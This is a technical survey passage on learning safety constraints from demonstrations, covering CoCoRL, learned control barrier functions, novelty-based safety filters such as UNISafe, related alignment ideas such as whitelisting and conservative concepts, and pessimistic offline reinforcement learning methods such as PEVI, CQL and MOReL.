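Safety doesn't depend on how varied the demonstrations are, but usefulness does. Lindner and colleagues prove that CoCoRL eventually does as well as the best safe policy if the demonstrators are exactly optimal, all rewards are linear in the features, and the new reward comes from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards. For a true safe set with three corners, 101 demonstrations are enough, by their formula, to keep the chance of doing worse below 10 percent. If the demonstrators are only approximately optimal, the corresponding formula gives about 1.65 billion with two features, a discount factor of 0.9 and β equal to 1. This figure is a poor guide to practice, where CoCoRL needed far fewer demonstrations.

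### Experiments in grids and at a junction

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in ten-by-ten grids with 20 goal cells and 10 limited cells. The agent earned rewards for reaching goals, and four constraints restricted how often it could visit the limited cells. During training, the agent took a random action instead of the intended one 20 percent of the time. They ran 100 random seeds in each of three settings, which kept everything the same as in training, moved the goals, or removed the random actions.

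The experiments compared CoCoRL with several forms of inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to explain behaviour by inferring a reward. They also compared it with an idealized imitator that stores the demonstrators' policies perfectly and picks whichever scores best on the new reward.

The other test was a simulated four-way junction with other cars. Each demonstrator wanted to reach one of the exits and had personal preferences about speed and heading. The hidden constraints allowed speeding and driving too close to another car in up to 20 percent of steps each, leaving the road in up to 10 percent and collisions in up to 5 percent. In one transfer test, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and the learner had to go straight. In another, the demonstrators drove among defensive drivers, who keep their distance, and the learner had to drive among aggressive ones.

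| Test | CoCoRL | Idealized imitator | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, unchanged | safe | same as CoCoRL | unsafe |
| Grid, new goals | safe | same as CoCoRL | unsafe |
| Grid, new dynamics | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Junction, unchanged | safe | safe, with higher return | often unsafe |
| Junction, going straight | safe | much lower return | more violations |
| Junction, aggressive traffic | safe | unsafe | often unsafe |

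In the grids, CoCoRL approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrations grew. At the junction, it needed roughly 200 demonstrations to reach a high return. The learners based on inferred rewards mostly avoided crashes, which also lowered their reward, but they broke speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with earning reward. They violated the constraints more often on a new task, probably because their penalties were no longer the right size.

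Some of CoCoRL's safe results at the junction came from a fallback controller that stops before the junction and earns 0. The system used it when the optimizer, which relies heavily on random search, couldn't find a policy inside the hull, as sometimes happened when the hull was small. Lindner and colleagues checked that every policy the optimizer did find in the hull was safe, so the safety record doesn't depend on the fallback alone. But someone had to supply a controller already known to be safe, which is easier at a junction, where the car can stop, than in most settings. The search may have been harder because the hull doesn't account for which direction is safer, so it could exclude a policy with fewer collisions than any demonstrator's.

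CoCoRL's advantage over copying appears when the dynamics change. A policy that was safe when a fifth of its moves were random may visit the limited cells too often once every move succeeds, and the imitator has no way to adjust. CoCoRL keeps the limits and plans again for the new dynamics. Its safety proof uses only the feature totals, so the proof still holds as long as the costs and limits stay the same.

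Learned sets of forbidden states don't transfer between vehicles as easily as limits on the frequency of collisions. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* points out that such sets depend on which failures the demonstrator could still avoid from a given state. For example, careful lorry drivers stay out of places from which a lorry can't stop in time, so a learner that applies the set learned from them to a small car will ban places from which the car could stop easily. A limit on the frequency of collisions has the same meaning for both vehicles.

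### Is it only replaying old behaviour?

Kim and colleagues call the approach elegant but object that it forces the learner to replay what experts have already done. They argue that such a learner cannot generalize meaningfully and might do extremely badly on a new task.

The objection is literally correct in the grids. The features count how often the agent takes each action in each cell, and the reward is a weighted sum of those counts. A weighted sum over a hull always reaches its maximum at a corner, and every corner is a demonstration. This is why the learner in the worked example drove exactly like B, and why CoCoRL and the imitator had identical results in the first two grid settings. When the goals moved, CoCoRL only selected the most suitable demonstrated policy, so its success depended on the demonstrations being varied enough to include a good one.

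The method permitted going straight at the junction, although no demonstrator did it, because the hull did not include the exits. The simulator describes driving with nine features, including one for each exit, but Lindner and colleagues built the hull from only four: speeding, driving too close, colliding and leaving the road. The learner had to match a mixture of the demonstrators' totals on those four and was otherwise free to go anywhere. If the hull had included the exit features, going straight would have been outside it, because every demonstrator, and therefore every mixture, would have had a total of zero for that exit. The researchers write that the method also works with all nine features but needs more varied demonstrations to learn that the other features are safe. To permit going straight, these would have to include drivers who went straight.

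So Kim and colleagues are right about a hull built from a complete description of behaviour, but too pessimistic about one built from a few well-chosen features. The second kind generalizes because the designer decided in advance that the choice of exit doesn't affect safety. The rule forbids unseen behaviour only when its measured features fall outside the hull. If the demonstrators had turned left or right because the road ahead was closed, CoCoRL with four features would have driven into the closed road. The proof would not have applied, because the true cost depended on a feature that the designer had left out.

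Kim and colleagues' method also requires outside information, namely the reward for each task and a class of constraints that contains the true one. A designer who has recordings but no reliable rewards may have a better idea of which features matter for safety. Kim and colleagues' method has the advantage when the designer knows the rewards but not the relevant features.

### When there are too many features

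Choosing a few features by hand is harder when the behaviour is language. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) adapt the geometric idea to the internal activations of language models. They note that Quickhull's running time grows as the number of points raised to half the number of dimensions, which makes it unusable with thousands of dimensions. Instead, they learn flat boundaries by training a classifier on examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and they steer the model's activations back inside those boundaries when the activations cross them.

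The new method keeps the flat-sided shape but drops the rule of permitting only what the demonstrations cover. It places its boundary where it best separates good examples from bad ones, so it can permit things far from any safe example, and it has no proof comparable to CoCoRL's. In classification tests on three language models, the learned boundaries were right on 84 to 91 percent of test cases. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) examines whether flat boundaries are the right shape. Its boundaries converged to just two planes, which gives some support to the assumption of linearity in that setting.

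Another way to keep the rule is to judge each action separately. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes a method that learns the probability that an action is safe in a given state, where "safe" means within the distribution of expert demonstrations. This avoids building a hull, but in a continuous space the learner needs some way to decide how close to the demonstrations an action must be to count as safe.

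### The same rule in alignment writing

Writers on AI alignment, which concerns getting AI systems to do what people intend, arrived at similar rules for a different reason. They worried that an agent pursuing its assigned goal would wreck things nobody had thought to mention. In *Worrying about the Vase*, a 2018 post by Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout), a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase in its path. Since no designer can list everything the robot shouldn't break, Turner proposes whitelisting, which means allowing a few kinds of change and penalizing all others.

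The agent assigns probabilities to what each nearby object is. When its actions change those beliefs, for example from "vase" to "shards", it receives a penalty proportional to the amount of probability that shifted. Changes on a whitelist, which is built from examples of acceptable changes, are not penalized. In 100 small random grid worlds, an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases, while the whitelisting agent broke none at reasonable levels of sensor noise. As the noise increased, the whitelisting agent began to fail at its task, in up to 10 of the 100 worlds.

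TurnTrout's claim that an incomplete whitelist leads to missed opportunities but not to unsafe behaviour is hard to accept in full, given the problems the post itself lists. The agent may try to stop other people from making changes that are not on its list, or put objects into protective storage so that nothing can happen to them. It could pass a strong magnet over a hard drive without penalty, because the drive would still be a drive. Like the closed road, this harm doesn't register in the features. If the agent came to see a tiled floor as a collection of separate tiles, pulling it apart would no longer count as a change.

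*Conservative concept boundary*, an Arbital article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies the rule to goals. Suppose a teacher marks 3, 5, 13 and 19 as members of a concept and 4, 14 and 28 as non-members. "All odd numbers" is the simplest fit, but it also includes −1 and astronomically large numbers. The list of four members is the most conservative fit, but it excludes every new case. The article recommends concepts that are both simple and narrow, such as the prime numbers from 3 to 19. Simplicity lets the learner go a little beyond the examples, as convexity does in CoCoRL.

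The article's main illustration is a machine that must make a burrito that is safe to eat. If it learns the simplest concept that separates burritos from other things, that concept need not exclude poisoned ones. Showing it a burrito poisoned with botulinum might not teach it to avoid ricin. A conservative learner would stay close to its positive examples, none of which were poisonous, so nobody would have to think of every poison. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes the intended result as a 21st burrito very similar to the 20 examples.

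Arbital extends this to plans. To make a burrito, the machine should prefer buying and cooking ingredients to using nanotechnology. If an unusual step seems much better, the machine should ask a person to check it. This allows exceptions to the blanket prohibition, but it relies on the person judging the step correctly.

The Arbital article warns that a powerful optimizer will search the permitted region for its most extreme member, which may be dangerous even if the concept is simple and narrow. CoCoRL avoids this problem when its assumptions hold, because every policy in the hull is then safe, however hard the optimizer searches. Applying this to burritos requires features that distinguish poisonous burritos from safe ones. Two burritos can look identical in photographs when only one is edible, so the article calls for a boundary around the burritos themselves, as the machine models them,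 instead of around their images.

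## How a learner decides that something is new, and how it becomes paralysed

Forbidding whatever nobody demonstrated is straightforward in a grid, where the learner can list the squares that appear in the recordings. But most robots move through continuous spaces, where almost every state is new. If the recordings contain one car travelling at 13.4 metres per second and another at 13.5, a car at 13.45 has no exact precedent. A learner that applied the rule literally could do almost nothing, so practical versions forbid only what is too unlike the demonstrations. This requires a measure of similarity, and each common measure leads to different mistakes.

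### Measuring novelty

The simplest measure of novelty is a state's distance from the nearest demonstrated state. The learner permits every state within some radius and forbids the rest. Which states it permits depends on the units. Suppose the radius is 1, with position in metres and speed in metres per second. A car 2 metres from any recorded position then counts as new. If the designer switches to kilometres and keeps the radius at 1, a car 900 metres off the road counts as familiar. Distance also doesn't account for what lies between two states, so a state 20 centimetres from a recorded one may be over the edge of a cliff.

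Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, use a refinement of distance to find the safe states in recordings of failed runs, since a car that eventually crashes may have been safe a minute earlier. They drop a state from the unsafe examples if it lies inside the convex hull of nearby states from successful runs. A large radius for "nearby" smooths over places where the true boundary bends inwards, while a small one includes too few neighbours and leaves safe states labelled unsafe. The radius is needed because averaging safe states is less safe than mixing the policies in CoCoRL's hull. If one car safely passes a pillar on the left and another passes it on the right, the average of their positions can be inside the pillar.

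Density models estimate how often the data fall near each state, and the rule forbids states whose estimate is below some threshold. The estimate measures how common a state is, which differs from how safe it is. If a thousand recordings include a single emergency stop, a strict threshold forbids the stop even though a careful driver demonstrated it. A threshold low enough to allow the stop may also allow equally improbable states that nobody demonstrated.

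A one-class classifier draws a boundary around the demonstrations without any examples of what lies outside. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues consider overfitting to the expert's data a major drawback of this approach. Without the reward, the classifier also can't distinguish a forbidden bridge from an unattractive hill path.

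Another kind of classifier gets its negative examples from rollouts, which are runs of the learner's own policy. This puts the boundary where the learner goes, but it also labels everything the learner tries as bad, even when it is harmless. As the learner improves, the classifier receives nearly identical examples with opposite labels.

Finally, a designer can train several networks to predict what happens next and treat differences between their predictions as a sign of novelty. But the predictions can differ in a familiar situation because the outcome is random, or match in an unfamiliar one because the networks all learned from the same data and make the same mistake.

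### How features settle the outcome

All these measures compare descriptions of states, so the choice of description often matters more than the choice of measure. Suppose a delivery robot describes each situation by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the floor is wet, whether a child is nearby and whether the walls are blue. These features can combine in 1,048,576 ways. If each of 1,000 demonstrations shows one combination, together they cover less than 0.1 percent of them, and a rule that requires an exact match forbids the rest.

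Removing features changes this quickly. The table assumes that the demonstrations fall evenly at random among the combinations.

| Features kept | Possible combinations | Expected share covered by 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.095 percent |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3 percent |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62 percent |
| 8 | 256 | 98 percent |

Real situations are not spread so evenly. If the robot mostly meets the same few situations as the demonstrators did, 0.1 percent of the combinations may cover most of what it meets in a working day. The problem arises when the robot gets a new building or a new job and meets situations the demonstrators did not.

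Dropping the colour of the walls does no harm, but dropping whether the floor is wet can make the rule unsafe. Suppose people carried hot soup at full speed on dry floors but always slowed down on wet ones. Without the wet-floor feature, the two situations have the same description, so the rule permits carrying soup at full speed on a wet floor because the demonstrations appear to include it. Either deletion halves the number of combinations and raises coverage, so we can't tell from coverage which one merged safe states with unsafe ones.

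When the input is a camera image, a neural network usually learns the features. In one experiment in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023), a network compressed 64-by-64-pixel images into three numbers and was trained partly to reconstruct the images from those numbers. A small puddle covers few pixels, so omitting it adds little to the reconstruction error, and the compressed description may leave it out.

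### How an agent gets stuck

Suppose the recorded drivers always stayed within 0.5 metres of the centre of their lane, and a gust of wind pushes the learner's car out to 0.8 metres. No recording contains an action taken there, so a rule that permits only recorded state-action pairs forbids every action. Steering gently back counts as new, just as steering into the ditch does. The experts never showed the recovery because they never needed it, and recordings of better drivers contain fewer recoveries.

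The learner can still become paralysed if it instead judges an action by where it leads. If the car can move only 0.1 metres sideways in one step, every next state is still outside the familiar region, so the learner has no permitted action.

Control engineers have a tool that handles this better. A control barrier function h is positive inside a safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. In a simple form, it permits an action only if the next state x′ satisfies

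$$h(x')\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(x)$$

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Inside the region, this limits how fast the agent can approach the edge. Outside, where h is negative, it requires the agent to head back.

For the car, let h be 0.5 minus the distance in metres from the centre of the lane, and let α be 0.2. At 0.8 metres from the centre, h is −0.3, so its next value must be at least −0.24. Moving back by 0.1 metres raises h to −0.2, which is enough. If the road is slippery and the car can move back by at most 0.05 metres, h reaches only −0.25. The feasible set, the set of actions that satisfy the condition, is then empty, even though the car could be getting safer at every step.

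A safety filter applies such a condition to an existing controller. It passes the controller's action if that action is allowed and otherwise substitutes the closest allowed one. The designer has to decide in advance what happens when the feasible set is empty. CoCoRL had a fallback controller that stopped the car. Two comparison filters that Castañeda and colleagues built apply the original command unfiltered if none of 200 randomly sampled actions passes. An overly strict rule can therefore paralyse the agent or, with this second design, remove its protection when it is furthest from the demonstrations.

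The permitted set can be empty even when the rule is not too strict, because sometimes no safe action remains. Cao and colleagues note that racing cars operate so close to their limits that a small deviation in a bad direction can leave no way to stay on the track. Better demonstrations would not help a car already in that position. The car in the lane did have a safe way back, but the rule excluded it.

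Even if the filter permits recovery, the controller may be unable to continue the task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a robot arm controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. An obstacle blocked the direct path in every test. The filter located it with a depth camera and steered the arm around it, so it didn't rely on novelty. The results below are for one model, π0.5, trained on the same number of demonstrations in each case and tested in 20 runs per task.

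| Demonstrations | Filter | Runs without a collision | Put sponge in basket | Closed drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly direct paths | no | 0 percent | 30 percent | 45 percent |
| Mostly direct paths | yes | 100 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Varied paths, no obstacle | yes | 100 percent | 65 percent | 75 percent |
| Several ways around an obstacle | yes | 100 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |

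The filter pushed the arm into positions that were absent from the model's training data, and the model could rarely finish the task from there. A second model, GR00T N1.5, was affected less. With the filter, its success rate fell from 70 to 40 percent on the drawer task and did not fall on the sponge task.

The varied demonstrations contained no obstacles, but they restored most of the lost success because people had completed the tasks along curved and offset paths. The filter was still necessary. Without it, the model trained on varied paths avoided collisions in the sponge task in 80 percent of runs with familiar obstacle arrangements and 50 percent with unfamiliar ones. A filter based on novelty would have made the tasks even harder for the model trained on direct paths, because the detour would have counted as new.

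### Barrier functions learned from demonstrations

Engineers usually design barrier functions by hand, which is hard for complicated machines. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) showed how to learn one from safe recordings when the system's dynamics are known. They place a small ball around each demonstrated state and treat the union of the balls as the region to certify. They add a thin layer around this region and label sample points in the layer unsafe, although nothing bad may have happened there. They then fit a smooth function that is positive at the demonstrated states and negative throughout the layer, and that leaves a permitted action at every point in the region.

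These requirements can conflict. Suppose h must be at least 1 at the demonstrated states and at most −1 at the sampled points in the layer, and one demonstrated state is only 0.15 from a sampled point. Then h must have a slope of at least 13 somewhere. But if some points in the layer are 0.1 from the nearest sample, proving that h is negative there requires its slope to stay below 10, so no function can meet both requirements. Robey and colleagues warn that the fitting problem may have no solution for this reason, or that the resulting safe region may be undesirably small.

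The proof also covers only the balls and the layer around them. If a gust carries the agent beyond that layer, the learned function has no guaranteed meaning there, so moving in the direction that increases it may not lead back to safety.

A follow-up by Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, extends the approach to cars that rely on a camera and whose dynamics are imperfectly known. It requires bounds on the errors of the perception and dynamics models, and its conditions for a valid barrier depend on how dense the data are. The method finds the edge of the data without sampling a layer around it, by picking out demonstrated states that are near neighbours of few others. It labels these states unsafe, so it forbids some states that the experts visited.

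Castañeda and colleagues generate unsafe examples from actions instead. They train a model of which actions the demonstrators take in each state, sample random actions, and keep those to which the model assigns low probability. They simulate each of these for one step and label the resulting state unsafe. Every state labelled unsafe therefore lies just beyond the demonstrations, whether or not it is dangerous.

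They tested this in a simulated room with an obstacle and in a driving simulator, using a controller that ignored safety. In the room, the unfiltered robot spent 46.7 percent of its time colliding or out of bounds, and the learned barrier reduced this to 0.28 percent. A density filter reached 2.5 percent at its strictest setting, but it altered the controller's commands much more than the barrier did. An ensemble filter barely helped, leaving the figure at around 43 percent. In the driving test, the barrier cut the time in collision from 81 to 1.6 percent, and the ensemble again barely helped. The density and ensemble filters checked each action on its own, whereas a barrier also limits how quickly the agent approaches the edge, so it can begin to turn the car before the corner.

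In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (October 2025) get their unsafe examples by comparing what the expert did with what it could have done. Their method needs the system's dynamics and a reference controller that does the task while ignoring safety. They adapt Kim and colleagues' game between a policy and a constraint, using a filtered version of the reference controller as the policy. They then use the learned constraint to label new runs of the reference controller as safe or unsafe, and train the barrier function on those labels.

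This method applies the reasoning about the skipped bridge to barrier functions. The table compares it with the method that labels the edge of the data unsafe and with a barrier trained on the true labels. Each entry gives the collision rate followed by the success rate, in percent.

| Task | Edge of data labelled unsafe | Yang and Sibai | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot passing a round obstacle | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
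| Balancing a pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car passing a square obstacle | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Flying a quadrotor | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

The first row is a clear case of paralysis, because the robot hit nothing but reached its goal in fewer than one run in ten. The barrier had marked as unsafe part of the area that the experts used. In the car and quadrotor tasks, the same method caused frequent collisions and almost no successes, so labelling more of the world unsafe did not make the robots safer. With the pendulum, it even labelled states near the goal unsafe.

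The method of Castañeda and colleagues also did badly on the quadrotor, with a collision rate of 65.7 percent and a success rate of 2.8 percent. Yang and Sibai suggest why it does poorly on problems with few dimensions and dense data. An action that is improbable in one state often leads, a step later, to a place another expert has been. The same area is then labelled both safe and unsafe in the training data.

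Comparing the expert with a reference controller does not completely remove the forbid-the-unseen rule. In the first task, the recordings were concentrated around the obstacle, and the learned constraint also forbade the open space further away, so it would block a new task whose goal was there. The method also forbids too much if the expert departs from the reference controller for reasons unrelated to safety. Its performance depends heavily on the threshold between safe and unsafe, which the researchers set between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the task.

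In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) train a barrier as a classifier that separates demonstrations from the learner's rollouts, treating all expert data as safe and all learner data as unsafe. They train in simulation before moving to a real robot. In 20 trials with obstacles, two imitation learners without the barrier collided 10 and 6 times and never reached the goal. With the barrier, neither collided, and one reached the goal once and the other 13 times.

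The difference between 1 and 13 came from how the robot used the barrier. The more successful version used it to plan ahead, while the other relied on a trained policy that transferred poorly from simulation. Zero collisions is therefore weak evidence that a robot is useful. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that their barrier may suppress safe behaviour if the experts show only a narrow range of strategies.

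Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) argue in *V-OCBF* that barriers tied closely to the data underestimate the true safe region. Their method works backwards through recorded transitions and counts a state as safe if it is not a failure and a recorded action leads from it to another safe state. In a collision-avoidance task, this gave a larger safe region than the barrier of Robey and colleagues (a volume score of 92.6 percent against 81.9) and more safe episodes (98.3 percent against 92.5). A learner can permit more and still collide less if it has better information. Here, that was a function marking which states are failures, which safe demonstrations alone don't provide.

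### Counting unfamiliar predictions as failures

Some recent filters look further ahead using a world model, a network that predicts how compressed camera images will change in response to the robot's actions. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that uses these predictions to avoid failures, such as spills, that a classifier has learned to recognize. The filter's reliability depends on how accurately the model predicts the results of actions that nobody has tried.

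Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how these predictions can go wrong. They trained a world model on images of a car that never showed it entering a certain dangerous area. When the model predicted the result of driving into that area, the imagined car jumped to a safe place. The model had only learned to produce familiar images, so it predicted a familiar, safe-looking state. A novelty check on that state would not detect anything unusual.

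Their filter, called UNISafe, therefore checks the step from one state to the next. Several networks each predict a probability distribution for the next state, and the novelty score is

$$u=H(\text{average of the predictions})-\text{average of }H(\text{each prediction})$$

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If every network predicts that a block is equally likely to fall left or right, the average prediction is no more spread out than each one, and the score is zero. If half the networks are sure it will fall left and half are sure it will fall right, the score is high. This separates ignorance from ordinary randomness, which a simpler measure of uncertainty may confuse.

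UNISafe treats any step that scores above a threshold as a failure, like a collision, and plans to avoid both. It sets the threshold using conformal prediction, which calibrates a cut-off on data held back from training. Each held-back recording gets one score, which ignores a small fraction of its most uncertain steps. If there are 99 recordings and the threshold is the 95th smallest score, a new recording from the same source has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding it. This limits how often the filter wrongly rejects familiar behaviour, but does not guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar behaviour.

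In a test with 1,000 safe recordings and no examples of failure, UNISafe accepted 93 percent of the safe states and rejected 95 percent of the unsafe ones. A density model that looked only at the state accepted 99 percent of the safe states but rejected only 56 percent of the unsafe ones. Including the action raised the density model's rejection rate for unsafe states to 87 percent. The choice of threshold mattered as much as the choice of measure, since UNISafe rejected only 43 percent of the unsafe states when its threshold was 0.3 looser and accepted only 85 percent of the safe ones when it was 0.3 tighter.

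Seo and colleagues also simulated a robot arm pulling the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The trained controller often failed without a filter. They ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions and recorded how often time ran out with neither a success nor a failure, which directly measures paralysis.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Time ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
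| None | 58 percent | 41 percent | 1 percent |
| Known failures only | 68 percent | 30 percent | 1 percent |
| Novelty only, trained on successful runs | 71 percent | 28 percent | 1 percent |
| Known failures and simple ensemble variance | 54 percent | 18 percent | 28 percent |
| Known failures and UNISafe's score | 72 percent | 20 percent | 8 percent |

The method in the third row is closest to learning from safe demonstrations alone. It prevented about a third of the failures, and preventing half required examples of failures. The filter based on ensemble variance had the fewest failures, but it left the task unfinished in more than a quarter of runs and succeeded less often than using no filter. UNISafe's score allowed slightly more failures but left far fewer runs unfinished.

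The researchers also tried UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game of pulling blocks from a tower. They trained it on 720 recordings, 90 of which were failures, and then replayed 50 sequences of actions that had brought the tower down. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the filter that considered only known failures.

Seo and colleagues caution that a world model can be wrong even about familiar situations, so a low novelty score does not guarantee that its predictions are right. UNISafe also assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no unknown disturbance, such as a gust that pushes a car out of its lane.

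## Pessimism toward unsupported actions in offline reinforcement learning

Safety filters keep an agent away from unfamiliar actions because those actions might be dangerous. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning also discourage unfamiliar actions, but because learners tend to overestimate how well such actions would turn out.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or logs of people driving, and can't try out actions during training. Each entry contains a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. Safe demonstrations with known rewards are a special case, since an offline dataset can also include clumsy or unsafe behaviour.

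### Why untried actions look too good

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, illustrate the problem using a single choice among several actions. The learner averages the recorded rewards for each action and picks the one with the highest average. Suppose the best action is worth 1 and appears 100 times in the data, while ten others are worth 0 and appear once each. If the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 1, the best action's average is typically off by about 0.1, and each of the others by about 1. There is an 82 percent chance that at least one of the ten has a higher average than the best action. More data on the best action would hardly help, because the error comes from the actions that the data barely cover.

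The problem gets worse in longer tasks. Many algorithms learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. They repeatedly move this estimate towards a target:

$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here s′ is the recorded next state and a′ is the action the learner's policy would take there. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a′ may be an action nobody took in s′, in which case a neural network has to extrapolate its value. Because the policy picks actions with high estimated values, it favours those whose values are overestimated, and the error spreads to the states that lead to s′. An agent that could act in the world would try the action, get less reward than predicted and correct the estimate, but an offline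 learner can't do this.

### Penalties based on counts

Pessimism counters this by assigning low values to actions that the data do not support. Jin and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), works backwards from the last step of the task and subtracts a penalty from each estimate. When the learner can list every state and action, the penalty depends on a count:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\hat r_h(s,a)+\hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\hat V_{h+1}(s')\right]-\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n_h(s,a)+1}}$$

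Here n is the number of times the data contain action a in state s at step h, V̂ is the estimated value of the next state, and β now sets the strength of the penalty. Online algorithms often add a bonus of this form to encourage exploration, and PEVI reverses its sign. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and PEVI raises any negative estimate to 0, so an action that was never tried gets 0, the lowest possible value.

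In the example with eleven actions, subtracting 2/√n from each action's average lowers the best action's average by 0.2 and each of the others by 2. This reduces the chance that one of the other ten looks best from 82 percent to less than 3 percent.

If the penalties are large enough to cover the errors in the estimates, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

$$V^{*}-V^{\hat\pi}\ \le\ 2\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}\left[\text{penalty at }(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

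where π* is the best policy and V* is its value. The sum includes only the penalties along the best policy's own path. Four times as much data on that path roughly halves the possible loss, but recordings of anything else leave the bound unchanged. The learner can therefore outperform the people in the data. If one driver in twenty took the best route and the rest took slow ones, what matters is how many recordings there are of that route.

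Researchers call this requirement single-policy coverage. They measure it with the ratio

$$C^{*}=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{*}(s,a)}{D(s,a)}$$

where d* is the share of time the best policy spends on each state-action pair and D is that pair's share of the data. If the best policy spends 20 percent of its time at a junction that makes up 2 percent of the data, C* is at least 10. If the data omit the junction, C* is infinite. A value of 1 means that the data look exactly like the best policy's own behaviour.

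*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) uses a similar measure to analyse an algorithm with count-based pessimism. With data from near-experts, the algorithm's error shrinks as 1/N in the number of samples N, instead of the usual 1/√N, so a hundred times as much data cuts the error by a factor of 100 instead of 10. This is encouraging for learning from good demonstrators, as long as the new task needs the actions they demonstrated.

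### Lowering values without counting

Counts are of little use when almost every state is new. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the algorithm of Kumar and colleagues, instead adds a term to the training objective:

$$\min_{Q}\ \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^{2}\right]$$

The averages run over recorded states, and π_D(a|s) is the share of recorded actions in state s that are a. The new term lowers the values of actions the policy would choose and raises the values of actions in the data. Setting the derivative to zero shows by how much:

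$$Q(s,a)=\text{target}-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

The rarer an action is in the data relative to how often the policy chooses it, the more CQL lowers its estimated value, and the reduction grows without limit as the action's share of the data approaches zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value. CQL may still overestimate the value of individual actions that are common in the data. The required α falls as the dataset grows.

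This penalty depends on an action's share of the data, so irrelevant recordings can increase it. Suppose experts always pick the best of ten actions, and the rest of the data come from an agent choosing at random. When experts supply 90 percent of the data, the best action's share is 91 percent, and the penalty for always picking it is 0.1α. When they supply 10 percent, the share is 19 percent and the penalty is 4.3α. PEVI's penalty wouldn't rise, because it depends on how many times the action appears, and adding random recordings never reduces that number.

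*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL's performance fell in two simulated movement tasks as the share of random data rose. The paper proposes allowing departures from the recorded behaviour up to a threshold.

### Ending the episode at the edge of the data

A learner can also build a model of how the world responds to actions and plan inside it. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, make such planning pessimistic by dividing state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the learner can guarantee that its model's predictions there are within a chosen distance of the truth. The model then follows two rules:

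$$\text{next state}=\begin{cases}\text{HALT} & \text{if }(s,a)\text{ is unknown or } s=\text{HALT}\\ \text{the model's prediction} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \text{reward}=\begin{cases}-\kappa & \text{if } s=\text{HALT}\\ r(s,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

HALT is an artificial state that the agent can never leave. In the model, a single unfamiliar action leads to a penalty of κ at every later step, whatever its real outcome would be. A policy's value in the model is therefore approximately a lower bound on its real value.

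The learner may label a pair unknown even when its model happens to be accurate there, because it has no way to guarantee that accuracy. This is a false prohibition, and Kidambi and colleagues bound the possible cost. Apart from errors that shrink with more data and better planning, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\right]$$

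where R_max is the largest reward in a single step and T is the number of steps before the best policy first takes an unknown action. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, the most that any policy could lose is 20. The bound is 7 if the best policy takes its first unknown action after 10 steps, and 0.1 if it does so after 50.

The guarantee requires knowing the true dynamics, so practical versions need a substitute. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual one, which labels a pair unknown when several learned models disagree about it by more than a threshold. This detector has the same weaknesses as other ensemble-based novelty measures.

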